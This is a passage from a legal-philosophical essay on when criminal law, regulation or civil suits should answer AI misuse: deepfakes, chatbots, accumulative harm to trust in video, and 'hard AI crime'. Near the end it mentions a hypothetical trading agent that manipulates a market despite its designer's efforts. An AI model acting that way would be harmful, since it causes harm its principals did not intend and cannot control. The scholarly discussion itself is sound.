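Regulators also have powers between an order and a fine. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from the companies it supervises, inspect their premises, make their promises binding and impose penalties that keep growing until they comply. These powers are most useful against companies that intend to stay in business.

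### Rich companies and penniless individuals

Multiplying the chance of a penalty by its size, as with the fines for AI fraud, also gives a rough idea of how well these remedies deter people. For penalties in money, the size cannot be more than the wrongdoer is able to pay:

Expected penalty = chance of the penalty × the smaller of the amount ordered and the amount the wrongdoer can pay

Julia runs a company worth £500 million that saves £1 million a year by leaving safeguards out of its image generator. Karl is unemployed, has £300, and makes sexual deepfakes of former colleagues. The numbers in the table are invented.

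| | Julia's company | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 30% × £500,000 = £150,000 | 2% × £300 = £6 |
| Regulatory fine | 25% × £20 million = £5 million | 1% × £300 = £3 |
| Prosecution | 2% × £10 million fine = £200,000 | 5% × 120 days in prison = 6 days |

Only the regulatory fine makes it unprofitable for Julia's company to leave out the safeguards. The regulator knows where to find the company and can set the fine according to its income. Damages are much smaller because they mainly reflect the victims' losses rather than the company's savings.

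Karl has little to fear except prosecution. His expected penalty would be £6 whether a court ordered him to pay £5,000 or £5 million. Prison would give him more to fear, as would a criminal record, which the table leaves out. A legislature could therefore reasonably choose regulation for suppliers and criminal law for users, even if it thought both were equally to blame.

A £20 million fine outweighs the £1 million saving only if the chance of receiving it is above 5%, which depends on the regulator enforcing the law. If the regulator is timid or short of staff, lawmakers may want to threaten Julia herself with prosecution, since her company can pay a fine but cannot serve a prison sentence for her. British MPs backed a version of this in April 2026, when they supported criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images shared without consent (Figueiredo,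 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

### When suing is not enough

Graham argues that the alternatives to criminal law fall short for deepfake victims. Platforms can remove images and suspend accounts, and New Zealand courts can order them to take material down. But the victim usually has to find the image first, and the person who posted it can open a new account. Graham cites a 2019 estimate that about 94% of online deepfakes were on websites dedicated to deepfake pornography, which have no commercial reason to remove them. Platform rules also don't cover images that nobody has posted.

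Graham acknowledges that a victim who sues keeps control of the case and may be able to claim against websites and people who passed the image on. But several existing claims in New Zealand are available only if the defendant published something or intended harm. A lawsuit can also cost more than the victim can afford, draw attention to the images and end in an award that the defendant cannot pay. An order against one person does not stop others who have copies from sharing them. Graham also objects that damages put a price on the abuse without prohibiting it.

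Some of these problems come from how New Zealand has written its civil law, not from civil law itself. Parliament could create a claim that requires neither publication nor intent, and give claimants anonymity. To show the problem with requiring serious harm, Graham describes the prosecution of a man who posted semi-nude pictures of his estranged wife. A judge twice dismissed the case because her distress was not serious enough, although she had become depressed and anxious. A badly chosen threshold can therefore defeat a criminal case too.

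Even with better drafting, the victim would still have to pay lawyers and Karl would still have no money. Legal aid could help only with the lawyers' fees. Graham accepts that anonymous and foreign offenders are also difficult to prosecute, but police have powers that victims lack to identify people. For individuals like Karl, this seems enough to satisfy Feinberg's condition that no other means would be equally effective at no greater cost. The argument is much weaker when applied to companies, because regulators can find them and they can usually pay.

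### The EU ban on intimate-image systems

The EU has applied regulatory law to suppliers in roughly this way. Its ban came in a law that also made parts of the AI Act lighter, for example by postponing the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The preamble to the regulation explains that a provider may not put a system on the market or into service if either of two things is true:

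- the provider intends the system to generate or alter intimate material without consent, or child sexual abuse material; or
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The ban covers Farah, whose app undresses people's classmates. It is also clearer than English criminal law about George's position if thousands of customers use his photo editor's AI feature in the same way. He can keep the feature, but he has to add safeguards and respond to reports of misuse. Isaac, whose adult performers make intimate pictures of themselves, needs a reliable way to collect and show consent.

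Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. This standard suits a regulator better than a criminal court. A filter that was adequate in January may be out of date by June, and it would be harsh to convict developers because their competitors had improved. A regulator can warn them and give them time to catch up.

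Users break the ban only if they use a system to make the prohibited material, not if they get such an image by accident. The ban does not replace criminal law for someone like Karl, because it leaves room for prosecutions and lawsuits under other laws. But if a penalty for breaking the ban is criminal in nature, member states must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same conduct.

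The main side-effect may be on developers who publish their models for anyone to modify. Before the law passed, AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban could restrict open-source AI more than intended, and asked for a clear statement that it would not generally cover images of people who do not exist. The final text excludes images that do not show identifiable people, and under it, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how the developer releases the system. But safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". It is unclear whether deleting a few lines of code, as users of early versions of Stable Diffusion could, counts as significant.

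Regulation looks like the right first choice for established providers under Ashworth's checks. It is less promising against an anonymous developer abroad who has no assets in the EU and can relaunch a banned app under another name. The ban's start date was 2 December 2026, and it will take time to find out how many such developers it stops.

### Denmark's bill on likeness

Denmark is considering a ban that would cover much more than sexual images. In October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, proposed banning the sharing of lifelike digital imitations of people's appearance or voice without their consent, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Someone had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent. She wanted technology companies to remove illegal deepfakes quickly, and hoped the law would take effect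 at the new year if parliament approved it, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

The bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless it amounts to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others (Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026)). The comedian's video of the finance minister burning banknotes would therefore probably be lawful, but the fake confession on the night before an election probably would not, since it is hard to see as satire or criticism.

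A rule this broad will produce many disputes about what counts as lifelike, who consented and what is satire. If a platform wrongly removes a parody, the comedian loses some viewers and can ask for it to be restored, whereas a wrongful conviction would do far more damage. Quick removal also gives many victims what they most want, though, as Graham points out, it comes only after someone has shared the image. These are good reasons to begin with removal and keep any criminal offence for a much narrower group of fakes.

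World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) describes Denmark's proposal as a matter of personality rights, which give people control over the use of their identity. In *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, Bosher (2026) proposes such a right for the UK. It would arise automatically, last for 70 years after death and have exceptions for freedom of expression. She finds the existing mix of criminal, defamation and intellectual property law inadequate, partly because it does not protect performers who lose work to copies of themselves. A voice actor who loses work this way mostly needs payment or the power to refuse, which a prosecution would not directly provide.

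### The British amendments on chatbots

Britain's Parliament had to choose between criminal and regulatory law for chatbots in March 2026. Baroness Kidron proposed new offences with a maximum sentence of five years, which Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces. They would have made it a crime to:

- create or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, such as language promoting terrorism or content that "encourages activity which threatens public safety";
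- create or supply a chatbot without assessing the risk that it will produce such content; or
- release a chatbot without taking steps to reduce a risk that the provider has identified.

For users under 18, the amendments also covered pornography and material encouraging things like suicide, eating disorders and bullying, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

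The Lords backed Kidron by 203 votes to 148, de Wolfe reported for the broadcaster LBC. The same day, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson won a vote, by 83 to 64, to let ministers amend the Online Safety Act instead. That Act already imposes duties on online services, but Hanson and Levitt had told peers that its coverage of AI chatbots was uneven.

MPs rejected the criminal offences on 14 April. Two days later Kidron urged the Lords to insist on them, and complained that the government was offering only a report by the end of the year on what it had or had not done (Parallel Parliament). The government's approach prevailed, and the bill became law on 29 April, with chatbots due to come under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content (MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties*, 2026). Ministers were expected to do this through secondary legislation, which they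 draft under powers Parliament has given them (Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*).

Kidron's first offence would have been too broad. As worded, a developer might commit a crime because a novelist persuaded a chatbot to write a terrorist's speech, whatever precautions the developer had taken. The other two offences are easier to defend because they punish a provider for its own failure to look for a risk or deal with one it has found. They are close to the kind of rule-breaking offence that Duff and Marshall would accept.

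Jareborg's argument about need still counts against all three, because there are few major chatbot providers and a regulator can supervise them. But Kidron doubted that the regulator would supervise them effectively. She told the Lords that enforcement under the Online Safety Act had so far produced one civil fine, of £55,000. If she was right, the objection is serious, because even if Julia's company were certain to be fined £55,000, it would not give up a saving of £1 million.

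Kidron also pointed out that the government's power came with no definition of a chatbot and no time limit. Lawmakers should compare an offence with the regulation they are likely to get, rather than with ideal regulation. That comparison supported a reasonable case for the two narrower offences, at least for providers that ignored a regulator's warning.

She also objected that families had nowhere to go for help. The regulator had no duty to deal with individual complaints, and the police could not pursue a chatbot because it is not a person. The offences would have allowed the police to investigate the supplier. But requiring the regulator to answer complaints, or giving families a right to sue, would have helped them more directly without creating a new crime.

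### Does the last-resort principle add anything?

Jareborg concludes that the idea of criminal law as a last resort, or *ultima ratio*, has no independent force, although it sounds like a stricter version of Ashworth's principle. If it means that the state should not use a measure that is excessive for its purpose, it repeats the principle of proportionality. If it sums up all the arguments against an offence, it means only that lawmakers who are in doubt should leave people free. It would add something if it required lawmakers to try every milder measure first, but that is unrealistic. Nobody thinks laws against murder are illegitimate because no government first tested the alternatives.

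Jareborg reverses the principle for the very worst conduct, such as murder and torture. He thinks blameworthiness alone justifies making such conduct an offence, without any calculation of costs and benefits, but he wants to keep this category small. Most misuses of AI that raise a real question about new offences would fall outside it, so supporters of those offences cannot skip Ashworth's checks by pointing out how wrong the conduct is.

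The best reply to Jareborg is that a principle can be useful even if it only summarises other reasons. Legislators are under pressure to announce new offences and tend to overlook the drawbacks. A procedure that makes them say which alternatives they considered, and why those would not work, may improve their decisions without adding any new moral reason. Jareborg himself thinks legislators should be convinced that the reasons for an offence clearly outweigh the reasons against it.

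The last-resort principle's overlap with proportionality can be an advantage. Jareborg notes that proportionality is a basic principle of EU law, so it has legal authority that the last-resort principle usually lacks. Melander (2013), in *Ultima Ratio in European Criminal Law*, describes a 2011 policy document in which the European Commission linked the two. The Commission said that EU lawmakers must consider whether administrative or civil penalties would be effective enough before they use criminal law to enforce a policy. But Melander warns against reducing the last-resort principle to a question of what works, because that overlooks what is special about criminal law.

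In *Should the criminal law be a last resort?*, Husak (2026) says that fewer theorists now endorse the principle and that it has come to look timid. He considers it more urgent to justify using criminal law at all. He also thinks the principle's meaning in particular cases is so uncertain that it is "of minimal value" for reform, though he would not abandon it.

Máximo Langer, who defends a "minimalist" view of criminal law, replies to the first part of this that a society without police or punishment would still have powerful people, and might protect weaker people less. Langer also describes the Italian philosopher Luigi Ferrajoli's view that criminal law should protect offenders from private revenge as well as protect victims from crime. If the law did nothing about a man who made sexual deepfakes of his neighbours, some of them might take revenge on him. Ferrajoli admits that nobody can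 calculate whether punishment prevents more violence than it causes.

Husak's point about uncertainty is harder to answer. The last-resort principle does not specify how effective an alternative has to be, or whether a cheap offence is worse than an expensive regulator. Lawmakers who use Ashworth's checks still have to make these judgements, but the checks break them into questions that evidence can help answer. For example, the British debate on chatbots depended partly on how often a regulator had imposed fines, which a lawmaker can find out. Husak's earlier theory, as Langer describes it, keeps a useful part of the last-resort principle by requiring those who want an offence to prove that it is justified.

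Regulatory fines can also exceed criminal ones. A large company might well prefer a modest criminal fine to the maximum fine under the AI Act. A lawmaker who assumes that regulation is always milder could choose the harsher measure by mistake.

The solution is to rank penalties by their effect on people rather than by branch of law. A takedown order is milder than any fine, and prison is normally harsher than a fine of any size. How the penalties in between rank depends on the size of the fine, the wrongdoer's wealth and how much the conviction itself would hurt. If a regulator's fine could close a company, the company should have protections closer to those of a criminal trial, such as an independent hearing and a full right of appeal.

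## Harms made of many small contributions

Lena uses a video generator to make a ten-second news clip in which a fictional reporter stands in front of a warehouse fire that never happened. She posts it without a label because it looks impressive. The clip shows no real person, costs nobody any money and reaches a few hundred people. Over the next year, hundreds of thousands of other people post similar clips. Then a dam begins to fail, a resident films it, and many people downstream assume the video is another fake and stay at home.

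Those people suffer a very serious setback, but no single clip caused it. If Lena had posted nothing, the same people would have stayed at home. The law can deal more easily with a fraudster who sends 100,000 messages, because one person sends them all and each victim loses money to a particular message.

Feinberg called this kind of harm *accumulative*. As Kernohan (1995) summarises the definition in *Rights against Polluters*, the actions of many people together harm someone, although no single person's action is enough to cause the harm. One car emits too little exhaust to hurt anybody, but the exhaust from many cars can make the air unhealthy.

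Unlimited permission and a total ban are the simplest responses, but both work badly. The air becomes unhealthy if everyone may drive as much as they like, but a total ban on driving also stops ambulances and farmers on empty roads. Feinberg (1978), in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, made this objection to blanket bans on activities that are harmless up to a threshold. He treated drinking and owning guns as a separate problem, because most instances do no harm to society but general permission still leads to more harm overall. For these activities, he described licensing as the compromise between permission and a ban, but warned that it often has severe difficulties.

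A scheme like this works well for exhaust fumes, because a regulator can measure the total, decide how much is tolerable and share it out through permits or vehicle standards. But if an office applied it to Lena's clip by deciding who may publish news-like video, and how much of it, that office would be licensing the press. A scheme for synthetic media therefore has to limit the total without rationing what each person may say.

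### Where the harm principles break down

To punish Lena under the Harmful Conduct Principle, the state would have to show that she wrongfully caused harm or created a danger of it. Duff and Marshall discuss a similar case, in which people dump their rubbish in a river. One household's rubbish threatens nobody's health, but a whole town's does. They compare this with the man who leaves a gun in his car. The thief can shoot someone with that gun only because the owner left it there, whereas the other households would dump their rubbish whatever their neighbour did. But if the river becomes dangerous, each household has contributed to the danger directly, though minimally. Lena likewise contributes to the harm more directly than the gun owner does, but her contribution is too small to count as dangerous.

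The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, requires courts to dismiss a prosecution if the defendant's conduct did not cause or threaten the harm that the offence exists to prevent. If a legislature made it a crime to post an unlabelled clip, a conscientious judge might therefore dismiss most of the cases.

The Harm Prevention Principle does give some reason to punish Lena and others who post unlabelled clips, if punishing them would efficiently protect trust in real recordings. But the same offence would cover a film student whose clip only 12 friends see, and someone who posts in a country where hardly anybody else does. Duff and Marshall consider the idea that everyone has a civic responsibility not to add even minimally to such a harm, partly out of fairness to those who hold back. As with storing guns, though, this responsibility is too vague to enforce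 without detailed rules, which will also prohibit some conduct that adds nothing to the risk.

Jareborg rejects using the total harm from many acts to judge how serious a crime is. The combined losses from shoplifting are enormous, but that does not make shoplifting a serious crime, because the relevant harm is the one in the legal definition of the offence. The argument for treating Lena's act as serious is even weaker, because she has taken nothing from anyone, whereas each shoplifter takes something from a particular shopkeeper. A court could not justify a heavy sentence for her one clip by describing what happened at the dam.

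Kernohan argues that the leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from harms that are both accumulative and public, and concludes that pollution rules should aim to protect people's interests instead. If a single factory poisons a stream, the people who drink from it can say that the factory violated their rights. It is harder for the people below the dam to say this about Lena. A right normally gives someone else a duty, and no individual poster seems to have a duty to them that would have kept them safe. On one theory, a person who has a right can also release the other person from the duty, but one resident could hardly release Lena from a duty to protect everybody's trust in video.

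This is a problem for Feinberg's definition, which counts a setback as a harm only if it also wrongs the person. If wronging someone means violating their rights, the people below the dam may, absurdly, not have suffered "harm". The best solution is probably Duff and Marshall's, which lets the state regulate to prevent setbacks that wrong nobody, such as natural disasters and innocent accidents. Lawmakers could then regulate to protect trust in recordings, but they would still have to find some wrong in what a particular person did before making that person a criminal.

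### Does one clip make a difference?

Kagan (2011) gives an argument that would explain why each small contribution is wrong. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) describes its main idea as follows. If many contributions together do harm, then at some point one more contribution must trigger some of that harm. Contributors do not know whether theirs will be the one, so each contribution has a small chance of doing something bad.

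Suppose people in Lena's country post a million unlabelled clips a month, and every further 10,000 clips lead another 500 people to ignore real emergency footage. (These numbers are invented.) Lena doesn't know how close the total is to the next 10,000, so her clip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing it.

Expected harm of one clip = 1/10,000 × 500 people = 0.05 people

On average, one more person ignores real footage for every 20 clips. We would get the same figure by dividing the total harm equally among the clips, which is a large part of the appeal of Kagan's argument. Lena can no longer say that her clip makes no difference, because it might make a big one. She could still think the pleasure of making and sharing it was worth an average of 0.05 more people ignoring real footage, and she may or may not be right.

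The calculation depends on Lena not knowing the current count of clips. If a website published a running count and she could see that the next step was 7,000 clips away with an hour of the month left, her chance of completing that step that month would be close to zero.

Julia Nefsky's deeper objection is that there may be no steps. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each turn a dial up one notch, increasing the electric current through a victim. The victim cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next, but is in agony by the last one. If no single notch makes the pain worse, then no torturer has even a small chance of making it worse.

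Spiekermann argues that this is consistent, although it seems to imply that a thousand zeros add up to more than zero. Someone may be unable to tell each paint sample in a long row from its neighbour, yet see at once that the first and last are different colours. Similarly, neighbouring settings may feel the same even though distant ones feel different.

Trust in recordings may work like Lena's steps or like the dial, depending on what we mean by losing it. People who see the dam video either leave their homes or stay, so one more fake could plausibly be what makes somebody stay. A vague sense that nothing online is real seems more like the pain. Kagan's argument is therefore stronger for specific failures to act on real footage than for a general "loss of trust", which is how people often describe the problem.

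Parfit suggested that an act that makes no difference can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks why such an act should count as part of the set. She also considers the philosopher Christopher Kutz's answer, that people share responsibility when they intend to do their part in a joint project. This fits the staff of an organisation that floods a network with fakes so that voters will stop believing anything, but not Lena, who has no project in common with the strangers who post similar clips.

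Spiekermann's own tentative answer is that an act can be wrong because it could cause harm together with things that other people might do. This covers Lena, but it may also cover a tourist who retouches a holiday photograph, since trust would suffer if enough people did the same. A criminal statute cannot leave it to good sense to decide how many people are enough, though a moral principle perhaps can.

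This disagreement matters much less for large contributors. Milo runs software that posts 20,000 unlabelled clips a month to earn advertising money, and a large platform carries 600,000 of the million clips.

| Change | Clips removed | People who no longer ignore real footage |
|---|---|---|
| Lena stops posting | 1 | 0.05 on average if Kagan is right, perhaps none if Nefsky is |
| Milo stops posting | 20,000 | 1,000 |
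| The platform halves its clips | 300,000 | 15,000 |

Nefsky's objection does not help Milo, because large changes make a difference even when small ones don't. Spiekermann makes a related point about carbon emissions. One short pleasure drive may do no noticeable harm, but the philosopher John Broome calculates that a typical person's lifetime emissions in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life. Milo's conduct arguably falls within the Harmful Conduct Principle if he knows the total effect of his clips, but Lena's probably does not.

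### What ordinary contributors owe

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, thinks that people like Lena do have duties, though mostly different ones. Kahn considers cases where the outcome is worse than the sum of any wrongful harm each act does by itself. Sometimes the harm begins at a threshold, and sometimes each contribution is too small to matter morally. In what Kahn calls compound cases, the harm requires a combination of several different kinds of factor.

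Loss of trust in recordings looks like a compound case. Fake clips contribute to it, but so do recommendation systems that spread them, broadcasters who show them without checking, and politicians who dismiss genuine footage as fake. A law that dealt only with the clips might therefore achieve less than its supporters expect.

Kahn argues that people's main duty in such cases is to help create institutions that will prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently. Individual restraint is a poor substitute, since many people will not hold back and those who do bear an unfair share of the burden. Kahn adds a duty of restraint for emergencies, when serious harm is close, institutions will take too long to prevent it, and restraint could help. The last days before an election might qualify. So Lena should support sensible rules on synthetic media, and perhaps not post a fake news report about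 polling stations on the eve of a vote.

Imprisoning people for failing to support good regulation would be unfair, and Kahn does not propose it. But the duty to support such regulation helps with a weak step in Duff and Marshall's theory, from "this rule is legitimate" to "breaking it is wrong". If people already ought to help create a fair scheme against a harm they contribute to, they can hardly claim that the scheme's rules do not bind them once it exists.

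### Evidence on trust and elections

All of this assumes that synthetic media cause a large harm in total. There is less evidence for this than the public debate suggests.

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. One version included the part that reveals the video is fake. About one viewer in six believed that Obama had said the words, and about a third were unsure. The unsure viewers also reported less trust in news on social media. This is the best-known sign that fakes can damage trust without fooling anybody. But Vaccari and Chadwick did not randomly assign people to feel uncertain, so some of these viewers may already have distrusted the news. They also measured trust just after a single video, so their results don't show what a year of such videos would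 do.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, studied politicians who falsely claim that a true story about them is fake. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, such claims won politicians more support when people had read about the scandal. The claims mostly failed when people had seen it on video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media. The video result is fairly reassuring, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video became widely available. People who now see fake video every day may be readier to accept such claims.

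The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 pieces of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes that went viral during Britain's 2024 general election, and 11 during that year's European Parliament and French elections. It found no evidence that they changed a result. The count is useful against the claim that one very convincing fake will decide an election, but it is nearly useless for detecting an accumulative harm, which would come from clips that nobody noticed individually. To measure it, researchers would have to compare similar communities that saw very different amounts of synthetic media over months or years.

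A lawmaker should therefore treat the loss of trust as a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured well. Such a risk may justify cheap, reversible measures such as labelling, but it is a weak basis for imprisoning people, especially if each of them contributed almost nothing to it.

Laws against deepfakes can also add to the problem. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that general warnings made people more likely to disbelieve real political videos, without making them better at spotting fakes. A heavily publicised new crime could act as such a warning. Jareborg would object to the publicity for another reason. He thinks creating offences mainly to teach the public a lesson corrupts the criminal justice system, because nobody asks whether it is fair to use punishment for that purpose.

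### Election deepfakes in court

Legislators have mostly targeted individual election deepfakes, which are easier to describe than a general loss of trust. American courts have been sceptical of the broadest laws. In 2024 California passed a law that let candidates and others sue people who knowingly or recklessly spread materially deceptive content about an election, and that required parody to be labelled. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, challenged it. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck it down for violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The law was civil, so legislatures cannot assume that an overbroad rule will survive because it relies on lawsuits rather than prosecutions.

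The judge's reasoning in 2024 resembled Ashworth's checks. California had to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and the judge pointed to existing remedies, such as defamation claims, and to the possibility of answering false speech with more speech.

In the same litigation, the judge struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An American state that wants to put duties on platforms may therefore need Congress to act first.

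Minnesota went further than California and made some election deepfakes a crime. The person must have known the item was a deepfake, or been reckless about whether it was, and must have meant to injure a candidate or influence the result. In January 2025 a federal judge declined to block the law while a challenge by Kohls and a state legislator went ahead. Kohls's labelled parodies did not appear to fall within the law, and the legislator had waited too long to sue, so the judge did not have to decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

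The best-known prosecution used older laws. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice suggested that they save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. By then the Federal Communications Commission had fined him $6 million and settled with Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check callers' identities more strictly.

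One person planned all of Kramer's calls, so they were not an accumulative harm, but they show why a regulator might prefer to deal with carriers. Kramer said he would not pay his fine, and punishing him could prevent only his own future calls. Stricter checks at Lingo apply to every customer who tries something similar.

### When both sides plead harm

Opponents of these laws say that the laws do harm too, by frightening satirists and giving officials a way to silence critics. The Chicago votes on liquor stores were one of Harcourt's examples of how arguments about harm have spread.

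Harcourt says that in the 1960s, liberals used the harm principle to keep the criminal law away from things like homosexuality and pornography, because their opponents relied on morality and had little to say about harm. By the 1990s, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon was arguing for restrictions on pornography because it harms women. Opponents of drug laws, who had once called using marijuana a victimless crime, were emphasising the harm done by the war on drugs. The debate had moved from whether there was harm to how much there was, what kind it was, and how it compared with the harm on the other side. In his view, the harm principle doesn't answer those questions.

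Feinberg gave some guidance on probability, very small harms and how harms add up. But Harcourt quotes him as accepting that legislators must ultimately use their own "fallible judgment" to compare conflicting interests.

One reply is that the harm principle's role was always to identify conduct that society has the power to regulate. Whether and how to use that power depends on other considerations. Lin (2006), in *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law*, calls the principle "jurisdictional" in this sense, and quotes Kernohan's view that particular duties have to be chosen on grounds of justice and efficiency. Meylan-Stevenson (2025), in *Liberty, Harm, and Health*, similarly splits the decision about air pollution into two stages. A lawmaker first asks whether interfering would prevent harm to others, and then whether the benefits are worth the costs.

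This reply is convincing as an account of what Mill and Feinberg meant, but it accepts Harcourt's main point, because it leaves all the difficult questions to the second stage. Accumulative harm also makes the first stage very easy to pass, since almost anything people do will add to some bad total if enough of them do it. Gossip, retouched photographs and careless journalism can all erode trust. Lin also admits that what counts as harm reflects a community's judgements about good and bad, so people who disagree about those judgements may not agree on which conduct passes the first stage.

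More of the harm principle survives Harcourt's objection if its two versions are kept apart. The objection is strongest against the Harm Prevention Principle, because both sides can make predictions about what a law will prevent or cause. The Harmful Conduct Principle is more specific, because it concerns what a particular defendant did and whom that conduct endangered. The claim that fakes are destroying trust may be true, but it does not show what Lena did or whom she endangered. It comes closer to showing this for Milo.

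Claims about harm can also be tested. If a minister says deepfakes are destroying trust, and opponents say a labelling rule would destroy satire, researchers can look for signs of both. A legislature cannot use the harm principle to work out how much satire a given amount of trust is worth, and it has to make that choice openly.

### Duties for the few who control the volume

Lena's case looks hopeless for criminal law as long as we ask which poster to punish. The question becomes more manageable if we ask who can change the total. A handful of companies run the most popular generators and platforms, and a limited number of people like Milo post in bulk. A scheme could require:

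- companies that offer large generators to mark their output so that software can recognise it;
- large platforms to preserve those marks, show them to viewers, and report how much synthetic video they carry;
- anyone who posts more than, say, 1,000 synthetic news clips a month to label them.

Lena would have no new duties under this scheme. The generator would mark her clip automatically, and the platform would show the mark. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of generators to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way, with administrative fines for those who don't.

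The scheme can succeed even if some people still use freely available models to make unmarked clips at home. For sexual deepfakes, that gap would be a serious failure, because every image can hurt the woman it depicts. But an accumulative harm depends on the total number of clips. If 10,000 unmarked clips a month do no damage and a million do a great deal, a scheme that stops 990,000 of the million has succeeded. It would fail if most unmarked clips came from tools that the regulator could not reach, so a legislature should find out where the clips come from before it chooses whom to regulate.

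A civil remedy could support the scheme. An agency can often measure the total harm from pollution more easily than each polluter's share, so Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, propose making each participant liable for all the harm above the best achievable level. If three platforms together cause £3 million of such harm, each pays £3 million. Any platform that prevents £100,000 of the harm saves £100,000, even if nobody can tell whose clips did the damage. This approach needs a reliable figure for the total harm, and none exists for damage to trust in recordings. It also makes each company pay for what the others did. That may be acceptable as a civil incentive for large firms, but a criminal court should not convict anyone on that basis.

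The criminal law would then apply only to people who knowingly break the rules of the scheme. Suppose Nora is responsible for marking at a company that runs a video generator, and she discovers that the marks disappear when users download their clips. If she reports the fault and fixes it, she commits no offence, however many unmarked clips users downloaded in the meantime. But if the regulator orders her to fix it and she falsely reports that she has, she commits an offence. The same offence could cover Milo if he kept posting unlabelled clips after an order to stop. With so few companies to supervise, the regulator should rarely need to involve prosecutors.

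Nora might object that her company's clips made no difference that month, because the total was low. She may be right, and the offence does sometimes cover conduct that adds nothing to the risk. But it burdens her far less than a ban on posting would burden Lena. Telling a regulator the truth is easy, and nobody needs to lie to one to make films or mock politicians. She did wrong by deceiving the regulator, whose figures everyone else relies on, so the prosecution does not have to prove that any clip damaged anybody's trust.

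The scheme may also change how much harm a single act can do. Duff and Marshall point out that some conduct becomes dangerous only once a rule exists. Driving on the right is typically harmful where the rule is to drive on the left. If nearly all synthetic video carries a mark, viewers may start to assume that unmarked video is real. A clip from which someone has deliberately removed the mark will then deceive people far more effectively than Lena's did. Someone who strips the mark from a fake evacuation order and posts it during a flood puts particular people in danger, so the Harmful Conduct Principle covers that person directly, and the prosecution does not need to argue that many small contributions add up to a harm.

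## Harms that cannot be traced to one responsible person

Nora, who lied to the regulator about her company's missing marks, is easy to blame once the lie comes out. With some AI harms there is no such person, or none that anyone can point to. This can happen for three different reasons:

- Nobody can find the wrongdoer. Someone cloned a girl's voice and took her father's money, but the police do not know who.
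- Many people each did a small part. Dozens of engineers, testers and managers worked on a system that hurt someone, and no one person's part looks bad enough to punish.
- No human had the fault that the offence requires. Everyone involved is known, but none of them had the necessary intention or knowledge.

Failing to identify a fraudster is a problem for investigators, but it does not weaken the case for making fraud a crime, because somebody still committed it. Harms that result from many small contributions, or that occur without fault, do pose a problem for the principles, because a conviction condemns somebody and it is unclear whether anybody in these cases deserves that.

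### Crimes with, on and by AI

Sachoulidou, in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, borrows a classification from Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas. In a crime *with* AI, the offender uses the system as a tool, as the voice-cloning fraudster did. In a crime *on* AI, the system is the target, as when someone tampers with a bank's fraud detector. In a crime *by* AI, the system itself does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Sachoulidou treats the AI in such a case as an intermediary, whose act matters to criminal law only if a court can attribute it to a human or if it helps the court judge what a human did.

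Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, similarly distinguishes "malicious" interactions, which someone designs or uses to cause harm, from "dangerous" ones, which are lawful but can cause unintended harm.

Many crimes by AI can be traced to a guilty human, such as a manager who knew that a self-driving car could not see cyclists and sold it anyway. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "hard AI crime" for cases that cannot. Too many people may have contributed for a court to work out what each did, or each person's mistake may have been too slight to deserve punishment. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’: The Deterrence Turn*, give the example of a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They think neither a human nor the machine can legitimately be punished for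 this.

The word "crime" is a little misleading here. If a tree that nobody had neglected falls on a walker and kills them, the death is not a homicide. Market manipulation that is nobody's fault is likewise a harm, but calling it a crime assumes that criminal law should deal with it.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

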